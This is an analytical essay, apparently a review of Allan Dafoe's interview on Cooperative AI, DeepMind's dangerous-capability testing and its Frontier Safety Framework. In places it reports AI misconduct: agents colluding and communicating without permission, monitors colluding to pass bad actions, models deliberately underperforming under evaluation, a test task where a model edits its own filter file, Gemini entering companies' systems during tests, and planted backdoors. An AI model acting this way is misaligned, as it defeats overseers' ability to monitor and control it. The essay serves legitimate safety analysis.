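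Simple software already provides small examples. Dafoe mentions booksellers' pricing programs that drove a book's price into the millions. In the best-known case, on Amazon in 2011, one seller's program set its price at 0.998 times a rival's, while the rival's set its own at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book to $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. A textbook on fly genetics reached that price while both programs followed their owners' instructions. Wiblin worries about a military version, in which AI systems could escalate a conflict in minutes when the same steps would take human leaders weeks.

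The other half of the claim assumes a world that has solved only 90% of alignment, where people know that their models behave well within certain limits but can't be trusted beyond them. If governments can coordinate, they can agree to stay within those limits, or appoint a sensible decision-maker to judge the risks for everyone.

This half is much weaker, because it assumes that people know where the limits are. If a system hides its misalignment, all the world's governments could agree on the same wrong limit. Coordination would still give people valuable time to investigate, but somebody would have to use that time to do alignment research. If alignment were never solved, people would also have to give up the most capable systems indefinitely and stop anyone from building them. So the argument makes a good case for working on coordination alongside alignment, but not for replacing alignment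 work with it.

### What stops people from making good deals

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the research programme that follows from this. Cooperative AI studies how AI can help people and machines find ways to make themselves jointly better off. It is mostly about "horizontal" relationships, among several parties whose wishes all count, whereas alignment concerns the "vertical" relationship between a person and the machine that works for them. The paper led to the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million for such work, according to a summary of the same name by GovAI, Dafoe's former centre. Dafoe helped to found the foundation, which has concentrated on building environments and benchmarks that measure cooperative skill, so that developers have something to compete on.

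Part of the complaint in 2020 was that AI researchers had spent too much effort on games like chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In most situations in life, both sides can gain. By a rough count of citations, about 10–15% of the multi-agent research cited in machine-learning papers was about pure conflict of this kind, compared with 2% for economics papers.

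People may still miss out on the benefits of cooperation for several reasons, one of which is a lack of information. For example, a researcher who would happily work on either of two problems with a colleague may choose the wrong one if they don't know which the colleague prefers. A conversation is enough to solve this. But when the two sides' interests conflict, each has a reason to mislead the other, and honest statements become hard to tell from bluffs. Dafoe suggests that AI might help by letting two parties' AI delegates bargain inside a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there isn't one. Neither side would then have to fear that what it revealed would be used against it.

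A commitment problem is harder, because it can remain when everybody knows everything. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe and his co-authors give it these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each cooperate by pausing AI development or carry on with it. If B pauses, A gets 1.5 by carrying on and 1 by pausing. If B carries on, A gets 0 by carrying on and −0.5 by pausing. A does better by carrying on either way, and so does B, so both get 0 when they could have had 1. Talking doesn't help, since each would break its promise.

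Now suppose A can bind itself to pause if, and only if, B pauses. B then gets 1 for pausing and 0 for carrying on, so B pauses and both get 1. The condition matters because if A bound itself to pause whatever B did, B would carry on and get 1.5, leaving A with −0.5. A also has to be able to see whether B pauses, or it can't carry out its commitment.

Repeated interaction can partly substitute for a treaty. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *q*, and a country that defects once never gets cooperation again. Cooperating throughout is worth 1/(1 − *q*) on average, while defecting is worth 1.5 at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if *q* is at least one third, which is not very demanding. But if both countries believe that the winner of a race to AGI will dominate for good, neither expects another round, so *q* is close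 to zero.

Wiblin complained that people often end an analysis of AI by saying that the world needs to solve the commitment problem, which is a bit like saying that it needs a theory of consciousness. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on a solution. The most compelling proposal he has heard, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for two rivals' AI systems to build a third together, each checking at every step that the other hasn't hidden anything in it. The rivals would then hand decisions over to the third system.

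Dafoe points out that a builder can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses a model's behaviour, and make it subtle enough to mislead an inspector who reads the model's internal workings. Governments might want backdoors in their own models, so that a thief could never trust a stolen copy. Shulman's proposal would be very valuable if it worked, but it requires people to be able to inspect a model that a hostile state helped to build, which is at least as hard as inspecting one of their own.

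### A skilled negotiator need not be nice

Wiblin also wondered why anyone needed this research when chatbots are already so pleasant. Dafoe replied that niceness is different from cooperative skill. Someone selling a house wants an agent who is loyal to them and can still find a price that both sides will accept, not one who feels sorry for the buyer and knocks off £20,000. Dafoe expects people to want the same from AI negotiators, so the generous manner of today's assistants may not last once they have to bargain. He said that how skilled they are at cooperating is an open question.

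*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides some evidence. Models played a game in which each player either keeps its points or puts them into a pool that grows and is then shared among everyone. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed only 20% of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

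The 96% and 20% mostly measure willingness to cooperate, since a selfish player who won't meet the others again does best by keeping the points. The repeated games are more relevant to Dafoe's question, because there even a selfish group should reach the larger shared reward if it is skilled. More reasoning alone did not produce that skill. Both models are old, and a game with points is very different from a trade negotiation, so these results are only weak evidence about current systems.

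### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people cooperate with each other, and Dafoe cites research from his own company as an example. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of rational public debate. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, discussed questions like whether to lower the voting age to 16.

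Each person first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners. The members rank these statements and criticise the one they like best. The system then writes revised versions, which the members also rank.

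Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediator earned a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. That advantage is real but modest, and the human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might well have beaten the machine.

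The change in people's opinions is more impressive. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of an issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, where people read each other's opinions without mediation, agreement didn't rise. The machine didn't produce this agreement by ignoring dissenters, since minorities made up 29% of members on average but their views had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. The pattern largely held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, though opinions on Brexit didn't move.

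The system cannot check facts, so a misinformed group can get a well-written but inaccurate statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, adds that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write in standard English. If so, it would misrepresent their votes before voting begins.

The experiment's main limitation as support for Dafoe's larger argument is that the participants had nothing at stake. They didn't have to give anything up after endorsing a statement and couldn't gain by going back on it. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help with information and communication, but it doesn't test commitment, the problem that matters most between rival governments.

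### Will capable AI learn to cooperate anyway?

Wiblin's first reaction to the 2020 paper was that any agent good at its job would have to learn to cooperate, so companies would develop this ability without encouragement. Dafoe calls the extreme version of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that as AI approaches AGI, its ability to cooperate will grow so much that it can solve the world's coordination problems. He associates the idea with Shulman and with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. If it is right, people can concentrate on alignment and leave the rest to AGI.

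There are some reasons to think AI systems could cooperate well. Wiblin noted that AI systems can exchange far more words than human diplomats would have patience for. A model's owner can also let the other side test an exact copy, to see how it behaves in a thousand similar deals.

Dafoe answers that AI systems may find it harder to understand each other than people do. Humans share a biology and want a fairly narrow range of things, and democracies can read each other's newspapers. An AI might have alien goals, and might stake a whole company on an even chance of doubling its value or losing everything, which few people would do. Opening up a model's internals for inspection would help, but a negotiator has little reason to give the other side that access. He also argues, more modestly, that even if cooperative skill is bound to come, it would be better to have it before the most dangerous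 systems than after.

Dafoe suspects that the market would soon have supplied much of safety research anyway, and the same doubt applies to Cooperative AI. Companies will pay for agents that strike good bargains for their customers. They have much less reason to pay for ways of verifying a treaty between governments, so that is probably where Cooperative AI would make a difference, if it makes one at all.

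### Who loses when AI systems cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather AI learned social skills late. As Dafoe describes their view, an AI that is superhuman at materials science but bad at dealing with people could bring great benefits without being able to outwit those in charge of it. Dafoe would rather AI learned social skills early, because rapid technological change will cause disruptions that people can manage only if they cooperate better than they do now.

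Dafoe and colleagues accept much of this worry in their paper. Understanding what someone wants helps a system threaten them as well as make them an offer, and learning to recognise lies teaches it something about telling them. They reply that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them unchanged, whereas gains in the ability to cooperate add up. The argument is reasonable for two countries with similar AI systems. It doesn't work between an AI and the people supervising it, the case Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about, because only the AI is gaining these abilities.

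Even honest cooperation can hurt outsiders. Companies that fix prices are cooperating, and so are criminals. Wiblin attributed much of the Mafia's power to how well its members cooperate. Dafoe replied that cooperation resembles trade, which can take business away from some people but eventually leaves nearly everyone better off. But trade benefits those who have something to offer. Wiblin brought up factory-farmed animals, which can't negotiate and have arguably suffered terribly from human cooperation. Dafoe accepted this as a possible warning for humans, who could become the outsiders if AI systems learn to deal with each other much faster and more reliably than with people.

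Collusion among AI systems would also undermine the common safety method of using some models to watch others. If three monitors each miss one bad action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they collude, they can let every one through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the main ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR found that large numbers of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated without permission and acted together.

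Dafoe had called collusion probably one of the biggest drawbacks of his programme from the standpoint of AGI safety. He said that researchers should investigate it first, and that global coordination matters enough to justify the risk. That reply looks weaker after METR's report. But the agents learned to work together without much help from Cooperative AI, so holding back the research would not have prevented it. Cooperation was also easier for them because they came from one developer and presumably wanted much the same thing. Agents working for rival governments would have to cooperate despite wanting different things, and METR's finding is little evidence of whether they could.

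## Testing models and setting limits at Google DeepMind

Dafoe did most of his work on cooperation before he joined Google DeepMind, and he discusses it in a personal capacity. About two thirds of the way through the 2025 interview, Wiblin asks to talk to him "as a DeepMind employee for a little bit". From then on, Dafoe often gives Google's position as well as his own. Few directors would criticise their employer on a podcast, so his account of the company needs checking against what it has done.

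### Advising from the inside

While he ran GovAI, Dafoe also informally advised Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, on AGI. He told 80,000 Hours that he could be more useful inside the company, where he would understand the decisions it faced and could reach many more of the people making them. He thinks that in a crisis a great deal depends on who is present and what ideas they bring. He also wanted to strengthen leaders who were wise, careful about safety and competent, as he judged Hassabis and Legg to be, because "clumsy hands" can do harm despite good intentions.

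This is in slight tension with his theory that competition drives history, though the two are compatible if competition sets the long-run direction and individuals matter at turning points. A more practical difficulty is that leaders change. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave up running the company in August 2026 and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that several employees said they had resigned over an April deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's technology. Dafoe is still Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to his Oxford Martin School profile. He may have as much influence as before, but he bet largely on two people, and Hassabis, one of the two, no longer runs the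 company day to day.

Dafoe described his team as quite small, with three areas of work: frontier safety, frontier governance and frontier planning. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Google's Gemini. The safety staff test these models for dangerous abilities, forecast when such abilities will arrive and plan safeguards. Frontier governance involves advising on norms, regulations and institutions. Frontier planning involves looking further ahead to problems that may arise on the way to AGI.

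### Testing Gemini 1.0

Mary Phuong, Dafoe and colleagues published the team's first large set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (the skills a model would need to set up new copies of itself) and self-reasoning (how well it can understand and change its own situation). The company tests for biological threats separately.

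In one self-reasoning task, the model has to write something like an e-mail that includes certain words, but a filter blanks them out. The model can look around a mock-up of the directory it runs in, where a file lists the filtered words. To succeed, it has to notice that the words are missing, look for the cause, find the file and delete the words from it. In another task, the model must answer questions about two historical events, one from after its training data ends, and it may make only one web search. It should use the search for the later event, which requires some awareness of the limits of its knowledge.

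Gemini did badly at self-reasoning. On a five-point scale that Dafoe called very subjective, the team gave it between 1 and 2 for both self-reasoning and cybersecurity, 2 for self-proliferation and 3 for persuasion. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), shows that the models could solve entry-level hacking exercises on practice systems but struggled when an exercise needed longer exploration and planning.

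The team also asked professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when later models would reach given scores. Dafoe did not give their predicted dates in the interview, but he found the forecasts reasonable and wanted other developers to commission their own. Developers can predict very precisely how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word of a text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will be useful to a biologist or a hacker. Wiblin compared this with self-driving cars, saying that one that is right 99% of the time is useless and that nobody knew in advance how much more reliable it would need to be.

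### What a test can miss

In a dangerous capability evaluation, testers try to find the most that a model can do in some dangerous field. If that isn't much, they can conclude that the model is safe in that respect. This reasoning fails if they never reach the model's maximum, so they have to practise capability elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, prompts and time it needs to perform as well as it can. Dafoe's example was Project Naptime, in which Google security researchers gave language models an interactive environment, tools and room to reason, and found that the models did far better at hacking tasks. He added that it often takes months of experimenting to discover everything a model can do.

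Testers can miss a dangerous ability simply because they make fewer attempts than an attacker would. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts. Testers who try it ten times have only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times is almost certain to see it happen. Google DeepMind accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce some conditions, such as a classified network or a real crisis.

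Dafoe's account also assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. Better tools won't reveal the maximum ability of a model that deliberately underperforms. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now has a section on whether the model recognizes that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms.

Wiblin complained that company safety policies rely entirely on these tests, so one missed ability could make the whole system fail. Dafoe had two remedies. He calls the first "evals in the wild", which means watching how people use a model in their actual work. If security firms choose to spend their own money on Gemini, that is good evidence that it helps with hacking or defence. Academics or governments could collect such evidence too. But the model may have had the ability for months before this evidence appears, so he suggests watching early adopters.

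His other remedy is staged release. Google first uses a model internally, then gives it to a few trusted testers, then to more, and only later to everyone. Even then it keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters) private, so it can still add safeguards or change the model if somebody discovers a new danger. A company that publishes the weights gives up that option, because people will have saved copies.

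Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages in October 2026. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it went first to trusted cyber defenders, without the usual limits on hacking, and that businesses and the public would get it later. Gemini 4 Carbon also went to defenders first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). The purpose has shifted somewhat since the interview, in which Dafoe presented the stages as a way to discover unknown abilities. Here, Google already knew about the ability and was giving defenders a head start.

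Staged release can't prevent harm that a model does before the first stage. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reports that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. The 2026 framework is weakest here because it requires safeguards against misuse for hacking before the company releases a model externally, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. A separate provision calls for periodic reviews of models that might evade human control, including their internal use.

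### The forecast about hacking

Wiblin was surprised that Gemini had scored so low on cybersecurity when language models were already good at programming. Dafoe agreed that this was a natural area for them, and said he could imagine "quite significant capabilities in cyber" in six, 12 or 18 months, which is between spring 2025 and spring 2026 if counted from autumn 2024.

He was right. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a model at the dangerous level might follow within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026, at the very end of Dafoe's window, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. In *Are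 Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. More recently, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy.

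"Quite significant" is so vague that Dafoe could hardly have been badly wrong. Still, he said it when his own team's scores were near the bottom of the scale.

By late 2025 Google DeepMind was measuring the danger differently. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff studied real high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how much AI could reduce it. This is more informative than a score out of five. If an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 to find a flaw, a model that makes that step 90% cheaper reduces the total to $460,000. If finding the flaw accounts for only $50,000 of the $1 million, the same model saves the attacker less than 5%.

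### Can the newest models protect people from the older ones?

Wiblin worried that these precautions would achieve little if a less careful organisation could soon train an equally powerful model for a few million dollars. Dafoe, using Epoch AI's estimates, said that training costs fall roughly tenfold every two years. The fall comes from algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four.

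Dafoe took some comfort from the two-year gap because, if responsible people control the newest models, they can use them to defend everyone against misuse of the old ones. He called this "the win condition". It made Wiblin nervous, because somebody always has to control the newest model and use it well, but he couldn't think of an alternative.

The lead is now much shorter than two years. The best open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) are some months behind the best closed ones, and an attacker can download an open-weight model without paying for any training. Dafoe told Wiblin that open weights were probably the most important way for dangerous abilities to spread.

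Defenders also need time to use their lead. They have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw. If open models are six months behind, and defenders take one month to find a flaw and eight to get the fix installed everywhere, some users will be exposed for three months. These delays can be long where an interruption would do harm. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that, according to Google, Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, and a hospital can't casually switch its systems off for an update.

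Fixing security flaws is so far much slower than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers a review of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found and the company had listed publicly. Maintainers had fixed 217 of them, about 4%, and had reports of another 4,866. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so, which means the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

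Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued for open weights by saying that good actors have more money than bad ones. Dafoe replied that whether this is enough depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to prevent or repair the damage an attacker can do for a dollar. If defenders have 100 times as much money, they can cope as long as that figure stays below $100. He thought it might be far higher for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes time to distribute and people die in the meantime.

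Dafoe also thought that people in AI rely too often on analogies to computer security, where publicising a flaw is usually wise because somebody can patch it. Flaws in human bodies and social habits are much harder to fix. Evidence from 2026 suggests that, if anything, he overestimated how well publicising flaws works even in computer security.

### The Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024 to 2026

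Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on extreme risks in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. For each kind of disaster, staff identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in it, which the company calls critical capability levels. They test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches a level, and apply safeguards when the warning comes. The first version covered autonomy, biological threats, hacking and AI research, and the company aimed to put it fully into practice by early 2025.

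That version was six pages long. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, counts seven critical levels and describes tests every time effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of further training. Wiblin called the framework a promise to write the real commitments later. The second version came out on 4 February 2025, ten days before the interview did. It added measures against models that might trick people into giving up control, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). That September, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions to the threats it considered most serious.

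The current version, 3.1, is a 20-page document from April 2026. It has five critical levels and two new "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant harm. A model reaches one of the critical levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The company now tests a model before its first outside release, and again if it judges that the model has improved enough to matter.

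Two passages about competitors are what Dafoe's theory of technology would predict. In the first, Google says it may consider what other public models can do when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing Gemini adds little danger. This is reasonable for any single decision, since holding Gemini back would do little to protect anyone. But then only the first company to release a dangerous model has to justify the whole risk, because later companies can point to the first. The least careful developer could set the standard for all of them. In the second passage, Google writes that its recommended security levels will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

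His hope about defenders also appears in the framework. The company recommends only moderate security for models that could greatly help with hacking, partly because automated defence could limit the damage if somebody stole one. This looks optimistic given how slowly people are fixing flaws.

### Who should decide?

Wiblin objected that a company with a product to sell has an enormous conflict of interest in judging whether the product is too dangerous. He said he had found no serious person who thought self-regulation should be permanent. Dafoe agreed that governments and outside evaluators should have important roles, and described the framework as a first guess and an invitation for others to join in. He hoped companies would converge on one standard rather than each keeping its own framework.

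Companies have partly done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose published policies share a basic structure. Outside control has grown more slowly. The Argon report has sections on independent testing, but the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and names no person or committee with the power to stop a release.

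Wiblin then raised a complaint he hears from supporters of Pause AI, a campaign to halt the most advanced AI development. They argue that if this work might kill everyone, companies are imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it, and that people outside Britain and the United States have hardly any say. They want at least a vote in Congress or Parliament that the benefits exceed the risks. Dafoe answered that public concern deserves to be taken seriously and calls for education, better governance and visible benefits such as AlphaFold. He mentioned citizens' juries, in which ordinary people are paid to study a technology and advise on it. He denied that companies were proceeding without any democratic involvement, pointing to countries' free press, regulators and government AI safety institutes.

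That answer is weak on the main point, because letting people object to a decision through a free press is different from asking for their consent beforehand. Dafoe also said almost nothing about people in countries with no frontier developers, where regulators have little power over Google.

Wiblin observed that AI companies say they want binding rules but had not yet lobbied for any particular law that would seriously burden them. Dafoe thought this too stark. He cited Google's voluntary promises at the White House and at summits in Britain and South Korea, and said he was impressed by how thoroughly staff had listed each White House commitment and assigned people to fulfil it. He also called the framework a kind of proto-regulation that could later constrain the whole industry, and denied that it was "cheap talk".

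The first big test after the interview went badly. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, without publishing a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short document, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which put off the detailed report until the models were "generally available". Google published that report in June. In August, 60 British politicians from both houses of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it had made in South Korea. Google may have kept its word by its own definitions, but under them millions of people could use a model before outsiders could read how the company had tested it.

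Google's record on binding law is mixed. In 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta refused to sign, but warned that the rules could slow Europe down. In the United States, Google opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed shortly before the interview, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Dafoe's remark about proto-regulation has held up better. Companies still write their own safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents, but California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

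Hassabis has since proposed his own framework. The DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays by Google researchers and others but says they are not Google's official view, summarises it as a dynamic approach to testing frontier models that supports innovation and rewards responsible behaviour. Wiblin had asked for a company that would name a specific law, accept it for itself and want it applied to everyone. Among the heads of the leading developers, Amodei came closer to that with his November 2026 proposals than Hassabis has. Hassabis also no longer runs the company whose agreement would matter.
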